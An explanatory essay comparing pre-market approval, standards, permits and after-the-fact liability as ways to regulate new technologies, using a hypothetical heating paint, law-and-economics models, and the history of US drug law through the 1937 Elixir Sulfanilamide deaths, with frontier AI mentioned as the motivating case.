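# Why some technologies need approval before sale and others face only liability afterwards

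## Approval, standards and liability: what the terms mean

Under the *New drugs* section of the U.S. Code, nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce unless a government agency's approval is in effect. To get that approval, the applicant must give the agency full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe and whether it works. A car company needs no such approval of a new model's safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told someone about to market an accessory for child seats that it "does not approve or certify any vehicles or items of equipment." The manufacturer certifies its own product, and the agency checks afterwards.

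Both products can kill, so danger alone does not explain the difference. The question has become practical again because of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models that are at or near the highest level of capability of their time. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out a scheme for government approval of these models, based on aircraft certification. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether American courts would uphold such a scheme.

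### One product under six regimes

Suppose a company invents a wall paint that heats a room when a low electric current runs through it. The paint might overheat and start a fire. It also gives off a faint vapour, and when the paint is ready for sale, nobody, including the company, knows whether breathing that vapour for twenty years harms the lungs.

The law could treat this paint in at least six ways, which run here from the loosest to the strictest.

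| Regime | Who acts first | Who must prove what | Who pays for the evidence | While nobody knows about the vapour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | The victim, after the harm | The victim: that the maker was careless or the paint defective, and that this caused the harm | Each side pays for its own | The paint is on sale |
| Disclosure | The maker, at the point of sale | Nobody has to prove safety; the maker must state the hazards the law lists | The maker | On sale, with no warning about lungs |
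| Standards, self-certification and recall | The maker, by declaring that the paint complies | The agency: that the paint breaks a standard or has a safety defect | The maker for its tests, the agency for its checks | On sale, unless a standard covers the vapour |
| Notification with a waiting period | The maker, by filing and then waiting | The agency: that it has grounds to object before the deadline | The maker for the filing, the agency for the review | On sale once the period runs out |
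| Type approval | The maker, by submitting a design | The maker: that the design meets written requirements | Usually the maker | On sale, if the requirements leave the vapour out |
| Approval based on mandatory testing | The maker, by running tests and applying | The maker: that the paint is safe and, under some laws, that it works | The maker | Off the market until the tests satisfy the agency |

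The last column matters most for a new technology. When nobody knows whether the paint is safe, five of the six regimes allow it to be sold, and only the strictest blocks it.

With liability alone, no official looks at the paint until somebody gets hurt and sues. A well-known weakness of private lawsuits, which Ogus (2001) describes in *Regulatory Institutions and Structures*, is that people sue only when they expect the gain to exceed the expense and trouble of the case. If the vapour gives ten thousand households a mild cough, no household has much reason to go to court, and the company never pays for the total harm. Proving what caused the harm is even harder when the technology is complex.

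A disclosure rule requires the maker to tell buyers about risks and leaves the choice to them. Ogus argues that such rules are cheap to run and accommodate different tastes, since some people will accept more risk for a lower price. But a label informs only those who read it, so a tenant who moves in five years later won't see the warning on the tin.

Standard-setting goes further, because selling paint that fails the standard is an offence. A performance standard might cap the wall's surface temperature and let the company decide how to stay under the cap. A specification standard would require a particular method, such as a certain cut-off switch. Ogus generally prefers performance standards because they leave room for cheaper and better safety devices, though inspectors find specifications easier to check. Self-certification also lets the company choose how to show that its product meets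 the standard. In a December 2020 notice, NHTSA said that its published test procedures govern the agency's own compliance tests, and that a manufacturer may certify a vehicle even if its design makes those tests impossible to run.

Notification gives the agency a deadline for objecting. The American drug law of 1938 worked partly this way. As Salvador recounts, it gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, which Congress extended to 180 days in 1962. The 1938 law required the maker to provide evidence of safety, but if the overworked agency let the 60 days pass, it had in effect approved the drug. The deadline therefore shifted part of the burden back onto officials.

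In type approval, an authority examines one design, and the maker may then sell copies of it. Mark and Scher describe two separate certificates in American aviation law, a type certificate for the aircraft and its parts and a production certificate for manufacturing duplicates. The authority mostly checks whether a design meets existing written requirements, which works well for hazards people already understand. If nobody thought to write a requirement about vapour, the heating paint can pass every test and still damage people's lungs.

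### What approval regulation adds

Political scientists call the strictest regime in the table "approval regulation". Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, define it by the regulator's power both to compel a firm to experiment on its product before sale and to veto the product's entry or withdraw it later. Many agencies have a veto, but approval regulation combines it with compulsory experiments. This distinguishes it from "premarket approval", a wider term for any rule under which an agency must judge evidence and consent before a sale.

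Their model assumes that "nobody knows the truth" about the product, though the firm's guess is somewhat better than the regulator's. The firm pays for each experiment, the result is public, and both sides then revise their estimates.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose both sides start with a belief about the heating paint equivalent to ten past trials, of which four succeeded, so its expected quality is 4/10, or 0.40. The company profits from any sale and would sell at 0.40, but the agency requires at least 0.41 and refuses approval without a test. One successful test raises the estimate to 5/11, about 0.45, and the paint goes on sale. One failure lowers it to 4/11, about 0.36, and the company must test again or give up. A slight disagreement about the acceptable level of quality is enough to make the company pay for testing it would otherwise have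 skipped.

Carpenter and colleagues conclude that approval can raise consumption of a product because buyers trust what has passed. This result deserves some caution because their model has only one firm at the regulatory stage and, as they acknowledge, omits many of the costs. Ogus identifies some of these: the expense of scrutinising every application, the benefits buyers lose during the delay, and the chance that established firms will use the licence to keep rivals out.

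### What a victim has to prove

Suppose the heating paint went on sale without approval, a fire spread from one flat to the next, and the neighbour sued. Tort law, the body of law on compensation for wrongs outside a contract, offers two main ways to claim.

The older route is negligence. *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), a standard instruction that California judges read to juries, lists four things the neighbour must prove: that the company designed, made or supplied the paint; that it was negligent in doing so; that the neighbour was harmed; and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Under strict liability, the neighbour does not have to prove negligence, so the company may have to pay even if it did everything a sensible firm would do.

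In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) worked out how the two rules change a company's behaviour. If *x* is what the company spends on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident given that spending, and *h* is the harm, society does best when *x* + *p(x)h* is as small as possible. For example, suppose a cut-off switch adds $10 to each tin and reduces the chance of a $50,000 fire next door from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The switch is worth fitting because it lowers the expected cost per tin from $50 to $15, made up of $10 for the switch and $5 for the remaining fires.

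A strictly liable company fits the switch because it pays for every fire. A company facing a negligence rule also fits it, provided the court sets the required level of care correctly, because doing so frees the company from all liability. The rules differ in who bears the remaining $5. Under strict liability the company bears it and will tend to pass it on in the price. Under negligence the neighbours bear it, so the paint's price understates its true cost and the company sells too much of it. In Shavell's model, courts need only observe the harm to apply strict liability, but to apply negligence they must also find out how much care the company took and calculate how much it should have taken. This is difficult for a technology nobody has used for long.

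American product liability is narrower than Shavell's textbook rule, because even a "strict" claim requires a defect. California recognises three kinds of defect. The Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1202. Strict Liability* (2025) defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the maker's own design or from other units of the same line, such as one badly mixed batch of paint.

A design defect affects every tin. The California Supreme Court set out two alternative tests for it in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). The victim wins if the paint was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, or if the benefits of the design do not outweigh its dangers. Under the second test, once the victim has shown that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design was not defective. Weighing risks against benefits looks much like asking whether the company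 took reasonable care, and one decision cited in the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) holds that negligence and strict liability merge in design cases.

The remaining type of defect is a missing warning. Under the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), the risk must have been known, or knowable from generally accepted science, when the company sold the product. Courts hold the company to the knowledge of an expert in the field, so it cannot defend itself by saying it was unaware of published research. But if no scientist suspected that the vapour was harmful at the time of sale, the warning claim fails and the sick tenant bears the loss.

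The tenant might still try the consumer-expectation test, because under California case law the state of scientific knowledge is irrelevant to what ordinary consumers expected. One court applied that test to asbestos insulation. Even then, the tenant must prove two decades later that the paint caused the disease, despite having breathed many other things since. A victim who proves all of this can collect only what the company owns. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it could not pay for all the harm it might do.

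### When a victim cannot sue

The economic loss rule usually bars a tort claim for purely financial loss. If the heating paint burns a café's customers, they can sue in tort. If the paint stops working and the café loses a week's takings, the owner generally has to rely on a contract, which the seller may have written to limit its liability to the price of the tin. The rule therefore matters much more for products whose failures mostly cause financial loss than for products that mostly injure people.

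Preemption is the rule that federal law overrides state law, including lawsuits under state law. On 25 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to the weedkiller Roundup in *Monsanto v. Durnell*. A Missouri plaintiff had argued that Monsanto should have warned of a cancer risk, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The Court held 7–2 that this claim would impose a labelling requirement "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, which the federal pesticide statute forbids. The law firm Dechert notes that the majority relied on an earlier decision about medical devices and signalled that the same reasoning applies to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods.

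In the paint example, if an agency had approved the label without a lung warning under a statute with a similar clause, the sick tenant's warning claim would fail even if the company should have known about the danger. Approval can therefore replace liability as well as add to it. How much liability it replaces depends on the wording of each statute, and this affects how much a company gains from approval.

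### Permits, and who has to hold them

A permit requirement can mean almost anything from a formality to years of review. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit as an agency's discretionary permission, reviewable by a court, to do what a statute would otherwise prohibit, and distinguishes two types. With a general permit, the agency describes a class of activity in advance and anyone who fits the description may go ahead, so the activity is "permitted until prohibited". With a specific permit, each applicant must file evidence and wait for a decision, so the activity is "prohibited until permitted".

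*The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, a short essay in The Regulatory Review by the same two law professors, gives an example of each kind of permit. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers lets people fill in wetlands under certain conditions without any paperwork, whereas the Keystone XL oil pipeline had to go through a long individual review. For heating paint, a general permit might cover every product below a certain voltage. Under a design between the two, the company would notify the agency and could proceed unless the agency intervened.

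Biber and Ruhl's rule of thumb depends on how much harm an activity can do and how much one instance differs from the next. It favours a general permit when both are low and a specific permit when both are high, because only then is close study of each case worthwhile. They were answering the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who had called permitting a "racket" that invites abuse by officials. Biber and Ruhl (2014) agree that the power is vast and easy to abuse, but argue that Epstein overlooked general permits, which leave officials much less to bargain over. The concern about specific permits still has some force, because much of the cost of applying is fixed and so burdens small firms and newcomers most.

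Licences also differ in what they cover. An agency could license the paint's formula, the company that mixes it, or the electrician who connects it to the mains. Each licence addresses a different risk, because the company can mix a sound formula badly and the electrician can wire good paint incorrectly. Nuclear law concentrates on the plant and its operator. Mark and Scher note that a reactor developer needs both permission to build and a licence to operate. Licences for people suit work whose quality is hard to define in a written standard, which is how Ogus explains their popularity in the professions.

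Most technologies are subject to several of these arrangements at once. A car maker certifies its own vehicles, recalls faulty ones and defends itself in lawsuits, while the driver holds a licence. A drug company needs approval and may still face lawsuits. It is therefore more useful to ask which arrangement decides whether a product reaches the public while its dangers are still uncertain than to ask whether the technology is "regulated". For heating paint, the answer might depend simply on timing, if the lawyer Peter Huber was right that American law screens new risks and only polices old ones.

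## Explanations for why the law takes one form or the other

Huber made his argument in a 1983 law review article, *The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation*. Under the American statutes he examined, the maker of a new drug or pesticide has to persuade an agency to approve it, but for an existing hazard the agency usually has to write and justify a standard.

Huber's explanation was political. When an agency bans an existing product, employees lose work, owners lose profits and customers lose a product they know, and all of them can complain to Congress. Keeping a new product off the market may do just as much damage, but the people who would have benefited seldom find out, so few of them complain. If Huber was right, we would expect legislators to require approval for new products and exempt those already on sale, an exemption called grandfathering. He thought this could backfire, because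 a new product is often safer than the one it would replace.

Newness alone can't explain why some technologies need approval before sale. A car model launched this year is as new as a drug launched this year, but only the drug needs approval. Every technology was also new once, including the car and the computer program. Huber could reply that when Congress first passed a national car safety law in 1966, tens of millions of Americans already drove, so the car was an old risk that many voters supported. That accounts for how the law treats cars in general, but not for how it treats each new model.

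### Acting early or acting late

The British writer David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can easily change its course but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) presents a two-period model of much the same problem. In the model, nobody can learn more about whether an activity harms or benefits other people until a company starts it, and by then undoing it is costly.

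Compulsory testing before sale partly resolves the dilemma, because it produces some knowledge while the technology is still easy to control. If the dilemma shaped the law, approval should be most common for technologies that are hardest to reverse once people have adopted them. The record doesn't seem to fit that prediction. Drugs are the technology that needs approval, even though a company can pull a drug from pharmacies within weeks and nobody can quickly rebuild a city designed around the car.

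In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), the law professor Edward Parson revised the dilemma and looked for ways to overcome it. He described it as a tension between knowing enough to choose a response and having enough control to carry it out. On this reading, the dilemma can be mild or severe, depending on how much people can learn before release and how much they can undo afterwards. Drugs would then need approval before sale because trials reveal a good deal in advance. The weakness is that somebody has to judge how much can be learned and undone for each technology, and can easily do so after the fact in a way that fits existing law.

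### Who knows, who can pay and who gets sued

Economists have mostly started by asking when the threat of a lawsuit is enough to make a company careful, rather than why the law takes one form or the other. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four deciding factors: whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

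A hypothetical example shows how the first two conflict. Suppose several firms each own a chemical tank that would do $100m of harm if it exploded. Maintenance costing $0.5m a year cuts the yearly chance of an explosion from 1% to 0.2%. This reduces expected harm by 0.8% of $100m, or $0.8m a year, so the maintenance is worth doing. A strictly liable firm that could pay the full $100m would do it, because it would save more in expected damages than it spends.

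Now suppose the firm has only $50m in assets. It cannot lose more than it has, so the maintenance reduces its expected loss by 0.8% of $50m, or $0.4m. The work costs $0.5m, so the firm skips it. Liability has failed to make the firm do the maintenance, even though the law is clear and the victims would certainly win.

A regulator could order every firm to do the maintenance. But suppose that it costs $2m at some sites. The order gains society $0.3m a year at each cheap site and loses it $1.2m at each expensive one. If the regulator cannot tell the sites apart, a uniform order beats the failed liability rule only if more than 80% of the sites are cheap, because it takes the gains from four cheap sites to offset the loss from one expensive site. If the firms had been able to pay damages in full, liability would have led those with cheap sites to do the maintenance and those with expensive sites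 to rightly skip it, without the regulator having to tell them apart.

A firm in this position is judgment-proof, even though it has substantial assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. In the tank example, a strictly liable firm needs $62.5m in assets before the maintenance pays for itself. Under negligence the threshold is $50m, because a firm that takes proper care is not liable and so avoids its whole 1% risk of having to pay damages.

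Judgment-proof firms also take on too many dangerous activities. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100m in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Safety rules do not solve this problem. A tank owner with $50m in assets who obeys the maintenance order expects to pay $0.1m a year in damages, while the expected harm to the public is $0.2m a year, so running the tank still costs the owner less than it costs society.

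Compulsory insurance can solve both problems if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. A fair premium on full cover would be $1m a year without maintenance and $0.2m with it, so the firm would do the maintenance. If the insurer cannot observe maintenance, full cover makes matters worse, because the firm no longer risks even its own $50m. Another remedy is to require a minimum level of assets, but this shuts out firms that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case.

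A low chance of being sued weakens the incentive to take care, just as limited assets do. A tank owner with $100m who expects victims to sue only 60% of the time saves $0.48m by doing the maintenance, slightly less than it costs. As with the paint vapour, victims often fail to sue when harm is slow to appear, hard to trace or spread thinly across many people. The last factor, administrative cost, favours liability, because courts spend money only after an accident, while inspectors must be paid even if there is none.

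These points imply that lawsuits should govern risks that the people involved understand best and can pay for, such as felling a tree beside a neighbour's garage. Regulation should govern risks that need expert study, could bankrupt whoever caused them, or leave victims unsure whom to blame. Shavell thought American law roughly followed this pattern, though he acknowledged that interest groups also shape the law.

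Two later papers question how well Shavell's theory fits the evidence. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, point out that American companies grew far richer in the late nineteenth century. Since richer defendants can pay for more of the harm they cause, Shavell's theory implies that the country should have moved towards litigation, but it moved towards regulation. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, add that regulated companies are often large and well insured. Shavell has a partial answer, since a drug that harms many thousands of people could ruin even a big company. His theory depends on the size of the firm relative to the worst harm it could do, and both can grow together.

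### When both tools work better than one

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) explains why using regulation and lawsuits together need not be wasteful. In the model, firms differ in how much harm they could do. The regulator knows the range but not where each firm falls in it, so its standard suits the average firm and is too lax for the most dangerous ones. Liability leads those firms to take more care than the standard requires, and the standard raises the care of firms that would take too little under liability alone.

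In his numerical illustration, an accident might cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. Without liability, the best uniform standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. If liability is added, and parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard drops to $70. It then binds only those who could do less than about $13,000 of harm, because the threat of a lawsuit leads everyone else to spend more. If assets fall to $60,000 and the chance of suit to 50%, the best standard returns to $86.12 and liability adds nothing. A regulator can therefore set a lower standard only where the threat of a lawsuit still makes parties take care, so preempting lawsuits does more harm than it may appear to.

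Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is poor or escapes being sued. In their model, a firm faces a negligence rule but does not know how much care a court will demand. If *x* is the level of care, *C(x)* its cost, *A(x)* the expected accident loss and *R(x)* the chance that a court will find the care inadequate, the firm minimises *C(x)* + *A(x)R(x)*. More care reduces both the expected accident loss and the chance that the firm will be found negligent.

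Suppose expected accident losses are $100 at the socially best level of care, where another $1 of care would prevent $1 of those losses. If the firm thinks it has an even chance of being found careless and having to pay, the extra dollar saves it 50 cents in expected damages. If courts are fairly predictable, the dollar might also cut the chance of being found careless by one percentage point, which is worth another $1. The firm then gains $1.50 for $1 and takes too much care. If courts are so unpredictable that the dollar cuts that chance by only a tenth of a point, the firm gains 60 cents and takes too little care.

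A minimum standard of care helps when legal uncertainty is great and makes things worse when it is small. Kolstad and his co-authors gave genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty and car accidents as an example of little. On their account, new kinds of harm call for regulation as well as liability, while familiar ones can be left mainly to the courts. Even where regulation helps, the minimum should normally be set below the ideal level of care, because firms will exceed it in case a court is stricter.

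Their argument depends on the regulator being more predictable than the courts, and they assumed that its standard contains no error. This is doubtful for a new technology, because the agency may know as little about it as a judge does. They acknowledged that any uncertainty on the regulator's part would complicate their argument.

### What testing adds

All of these models compare lawsuits with a required level of care, so they do not explain why an agency would keep a product off the market until someone has tested it. Explaining that requires a model in which people can learn.

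Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* goes further than the approval model described earlier by examining which products companies submit to the regulator. The firm again knows more than the regulator, pays for every test and would accept lower quality. It can submit the product at once, run up to two public tests first, or give up. A promising product needs one successful test to satisfy the regulator, and a weaker one needs two.

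A firm whose weak product passes its first test may be tempted to submit it immediately and present it as a strong one. The regulator sees the same test result either way, so it may have to reject some submissions to discourage this. Products just below the standard are harder to keep out, but firms with the worst products never apply because they do not expect to recover the cost of testing. Much of the effect of approval therefore does not appear in an agency's list of rejections.

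Carpenter and Ting tested some of their model's implications on more than a thousand drugs approved in the United States over 25 years. Among larger firms whose drugs had spent a long time in development, the more experienced ones had fewer drugs later withdrawn, as the model implied. A typical increase in experience was associated with a fall of nine percentage points in withdrawals. The model implied the reverse for quickly developed drugs, but the evidence for that was mixed. The data are observational, so something else about experienced firms might explain the pattern.

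If this reasoning also explains the choice of law, approval requirements should appear where tests before sale can separate good products from bad ones and cost more than owners of bad products are willing to pay. The model cannot establish whether it does, because it assumes a demanding regulator from the start. It therefore does not explain why Congress gave drugs such a regulator and cars a different one.

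*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares approval with liability and with the power to order products off the market. In the model, evidence about the product keeps arriving after it goes on sale, often at a different speed than before. Society should keep testing while the chance that the product is good lies between two limits, release it above the upper limit and abandon it below the lower one. After release, it should withdraw the product if enough bad news arrives. Left alone, the company would start selling immediately and never stop, because it earns the same profit from a good product as from a bad one.

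If a company received all the benefit of its product, making it pay for all the harm would lead it to launch only when the expected benefit to society exceeded the expected harm. But companies often receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a new treatment is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, society gains $100m, of which the company keeps $40m. If it is bad, society loses $80m, and full liability makes the company bear the whole loss. Launching the treatment has an expected value of $10m for society but −$20m for the company, so the company drops the project.

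Henry and his co-authors conclude that the right mixture of approval and liability depends on how much of a product's benefit goes to people other than the company. When that share is small, a company under an approval regime tests too much. It profits if a doubtful product is approved and does not suffer if the product turns out badly, so it keeps trying for too long. Liability helps by discouraging this. When the share is large, the regulator should drop liability and approve more readily, to encourage testing. They say that the benefit to others is smallest for ordinary products, larger for aircraft and largest for drugs, and that reliance on approval rises in the same order. Drugs take about twelve years to get from early testing to American approval, while the Boeing 737 MAX went through less than two years of tests.

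This ranking fits the broad pattern, but it relies on judgements about the benefits, not measurements. Vaccines and painkillers both need approval, although a vaccine also helps people who never take it and a painkiller mostly helps the person who does. The model also shows what a well-meaning planner would choose, but gives no reason why a legislature would choose the same thing.

### Courts that make mistakes and courts that can be bought

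Schwartzstein and Shleifer agree that companies capture too little of the benefit, but they attribute the problem to mistakes by courts. In their model, a court can see whether a firm took precautions but may misjudge whether it needed to. A firm with a safe design can therefore lose a negligence case after an accident. Suppose a safe power plant would be worth $10m to its owner and $30m to society, but the owner faces a 15% chance of an accident followed by a mistaken judgment for $100m. The expected loss in court is $15m, which exceeds the owner's $10m gain, so the owner does not build the plant.

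A regulator that examines a design and certifies it as safe before sale can limit this risk, even if it sometimes makes mistakes too. Schwartzstein and Shleifer favour letting certification block lawsuits completely, known as full preemption, if society would still benefit from an unsafe product that the regulator wrongly cleared. If society would lose, they favour keeping lawsuits but reducing the damages. They suggest that preemption might suit some medicines with very large benefits but not cars or aeroplanes.

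On this theory, a company might welcome regulation as protection from juries, which is useful to look for in the cases. But preemption law fits the theory poorly. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal approval blocks lawsuits over medical devices, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that it does not block them for drugs. The theory also does little to distinguish one industry from another. On this theory, the benefits a firm does not capture include jobs created during periods of unemployment, but car factories create those jobs just as drug companies do.

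Glaeser and Shleifer's explanation starts from dishonest courts. They argue that in the decades after the American Civil War, large companies bribed judges and juries, intimidated witnesses and dragged out cases until their opponents gave up. Families of workers killed in industrial accidents received about eight months' pay on average, and around 40% received nothing. Between 1887 and 1917, regulatory agencies took over much of the courts' work.

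Their model depends on the size of the penalty. In the chemical tank example, care costs $0.5m and cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.2%. Suppose an inspector has a 50% chance of catching a firm that skips the maintenance. A fine of just over $1m is enough to make the firm comply. Under a negligence rule, the penalty has to exceed $50m because the firm faces it only after a rare accident, and under strict liability it has to exceed $62.5m. If corrupting the legal system costs $100m, all three methods work.

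If the firm is ten times larger, and its precautions and possible harm also grow tenfold, the fine for failing an inspection has to rise to $10m, and the penalties under negligence and strict liability to $500m and $625m. If corrupting the system still costs $100m, the firm will bribe its way out of either form of liability but will obey the inspector. Regulation in this model is crude, since it imposes precautions on firms that do not need them, but it survives because subverting it costs more than the fine.

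Glaeser and Shleifer attribute the American shift from liability towards regulation to the growth of business. A large but incomplete government survey in 1832 found 106 manufacturing companies with assets above $100,000. By 1917 there were 278 firms with more than $20m. Their theory implies that regulation should spread when companies become too large for the courts to control, and that countries with strong legal systems can rely more on liability.

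The model explains routine inspections and modest fines better than it explains approval. One agency decides at a single moment whether to approve a new drug, and that decision can be worth billions to the drug's maker, so the model implies that it should attract corruption. American legislators also extended approval to new fields long after the era of railway barons and bribed judges, so weak courts can hardly be the only reason for it.

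### Disasters and demand from industry

In many simpler accounts of regulation, something terrible happens, the public is outraged, and politicians pass a law. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the American drug law of 1938, describes this explanation as common among scholars. Its examples include the gas leak at Bhopal in India and the birth defects caused by the sedative thalidomide in Europe and Australia. A book can have a similar effect, as when Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* made it easier to pass the food and drug law of 1906.

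If disasters explain why some technologies need approval, the requirement would come soon after a visible catastrophe and be designed to prevent a repeat of it. Technologies whose victims die one at a time, or lose money rather than their lives, would not need approval. This is easy to check against dates, but the check must include the many disasters that led to an inquiry, a recall or a tighter standard and no approval requirement. A disaster can also explain why Congress acted when it did without explaining why it chose approval, which may depend on which bill was already drafted and who opposed it.

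The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors is worth a great deal to a few established firms, so they organise to get it. Customers rarely organise against it because it costs each of them only a little. If he was right, approval requirements should appear where established companies are politically strong and want protection from newcomers. Those companies should also support the law, win exemptions for their existing products and find the application process easier than small rivals do.

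Glaeser and Shleifer object that this gets the early history backwards, since the pressure for regulation in the decades around 1900 came from the public and populist politicians. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, questions the evidence usually offered for Stigler's view. He models a regulator that learns about products over time and responds to political pressure, and argues that larger firms may be protected even when they have not captured the agency. For example, an honest regulator might approve an experienced company's products faster because it has seen more of that company's work. The fixed cost of applying, which Biber and Ruhl described for permits in general, is also a smaller burden for a large firm, even if no one intended to favor it.

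Big companies' success under an approval law proves little about why the law passed. What they said and did beforehand would be better evidence, because it could show whether they asked for the law, fought it, or gave in once they saw it would pass anyway.

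## Medicines: approval after two disasters

The United States took sixty years to build its current approval system for medicines. Congress licensed the makers of vaccines and antitoxins in 1902, regulated drug labels in 1906, gave the FDA a chance to block new drugs in 1938, and in 1962 barred the sale of any new drug until the agency approved it. Medicines had killed or maimed children shortly before the laws of 1902, 1938 and 1962, so this history is some of the best evidence for the theory that disasters lead to approval requirements.

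### Licensed factories and honest labels

In late 1901, thirteen children in St. Louis died of tetanus after doctors gave them diphtheria antitoxin. The serum came from a retired milk-wagon horse named Jim, which had caught tetanus. *Biologics Centennial* (Junod, 2002) recounts that investigators blamed two officials for letting some of the serum be distributed instead of destroying it all. Nine children in New Jersey soon died from contaminated smallpox vaccine. The medical society of the District of Columbia proposed a bill, and Congress passed it in 1902 with almost no publicity.

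The law required a licence for the establishment that made the product. According to FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002), the first rules required producers to get a new licence every year, admit inspectors and put a qualified scientist in charge. Regulating the producer suited the danger, because antitoxin worked well and the children had died from a bad batch. Congress began requiring a separate licence for each product in 1944.

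For other drugs, the law of 1906 relied on labels. Makers had to describe their products honestly and disclose certain ingredients, such as morphine and heroin. The Supreme Court held in *U.S. v. Johnson* (1911) that the law did not forbid false claims that a drug could cure a disease. Congress outlawed those claims the next year, but only where the government could prove fraud. Makers still did not have to test their drugs, and they could legally sell a poisonous one if its label was accurate.

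### Elixir Sulfanilamide

By 1937 doctors were using sulfanilamide tablets and powder to cure streptococcal infections. That June a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted the drug as a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that sulfanilamide would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. Massengill then sent out 633 shipments of a raspberry-flavoured medicine that was 72% diethylene glycol, according to Global Health NOW's *Elixir Sulfanilamide*.

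The solvent destroyed patients' kidneys. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the deaths at 71 adults and 34 children. After doctors in Tulsa raised the alarm on 11 October, the laboratory of the American Medical Association (AMA) identified the poison. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to trace the bottles, sometimes from prescriptions marked only "Betty Jane, 9 months old". They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and those six had caused all the deaths.

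Massengill had broken no law by selling an untested poison. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it. Massengill paid a fine of $26,000, or about $250 for each death. EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths* describes the fine as the maximum allowed.

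The harm was easier to trace to the maker than it often is with medicines, because patients fell ill quickly, with distinctive symptoms, and the maker's name was on the bottle. The threat of lawsuits still failed to prevent the deaths, because it works only on a company that suspects a danger. A few animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the poison very cheaply. But a company that sees no chance of poisoning expects testing to save it nothing in damages, however large they might be. Samuel Massengill, the owner, insisted afterwards that the firm could not have foreseen the deaths.

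The first lawsuit would also have come too late, since the elixir did its damage within about two months. The evidence was less secure than it looked, too. A South Carolina doctor told an inspector that none of his patients had died, when four had. A longer history of large verdicts might have led drug companies to test their products, but liability law did not require anyone to check that Massengill had tested the elixir before it shipped the first bottle.

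Around the same time, a Canadian company asked its government for permission to use diethylene glycol in vanilla extract. Government pharmacologists wanted to know more about its toxicity before agreeing, and the company withdrew its request when news of the elixir broke. Frances Kelsey, who later reviewed thalidomide, recounted this in a memoir for the FDA.

In the FDA's own history, Ballentine credits the AMA laboratory with discovering the poison in the elixir. *Certified Safe* credits Kelsey, but she described a much smaller role for herself. She was a graduate student at the University of Chicago, where the pharmacologist Eugene Geiling ran animal experiments at the FDA's request. Geiling gave some rats the drug alone, some the solvent (diethylene glycol) alone, some the commercial product and some a harmless liquid, and Kelsey's job was to watch them. The rats that received diethylene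 glycol soon died of kidney failure, which confirmed that the solvent was to blame.

### A veto with a deadline

Congress had been considering a new drug law for four years when the elixir went on sale. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the first bill in June 1933, and Congress passed its much-revised successor five years and a day later. Cavers, who helped draft the original bill, describes the obstacles in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Magazines and newspapers feared losing advertising, President Roosevelt had other priorities, and nearly every congressman had an affected business in his district. Opponents expected some law to pass and worked to weaken it.

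The original bill did not provide for general approval of new drugs. Its drafters had instructions to keep the existing framework, in which the FDA acted after somebody broke the law. Cavers thought a broad licensing system would have been politically impracticable, and he doubted that science could yet support one. Ballentine writes that Congress added the new-drug section to prevent another tragedy like the elixir. FDA's *Part II*, an official history, also says the disaster reshaped the drug provisions and sped up the bill.

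Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin examined this change of course in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, drawing on Copeland's papers and the records of the FDA, the AMA and congressional committees. The case doesn't fit well with the idea that public outrage forced the law through. The deaths horrified people, and a bereaved mother wrote to Roosevelt asking for action. But Cavers found that the *New York Times* had put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. He suspected that few Americans knew the law had passed.

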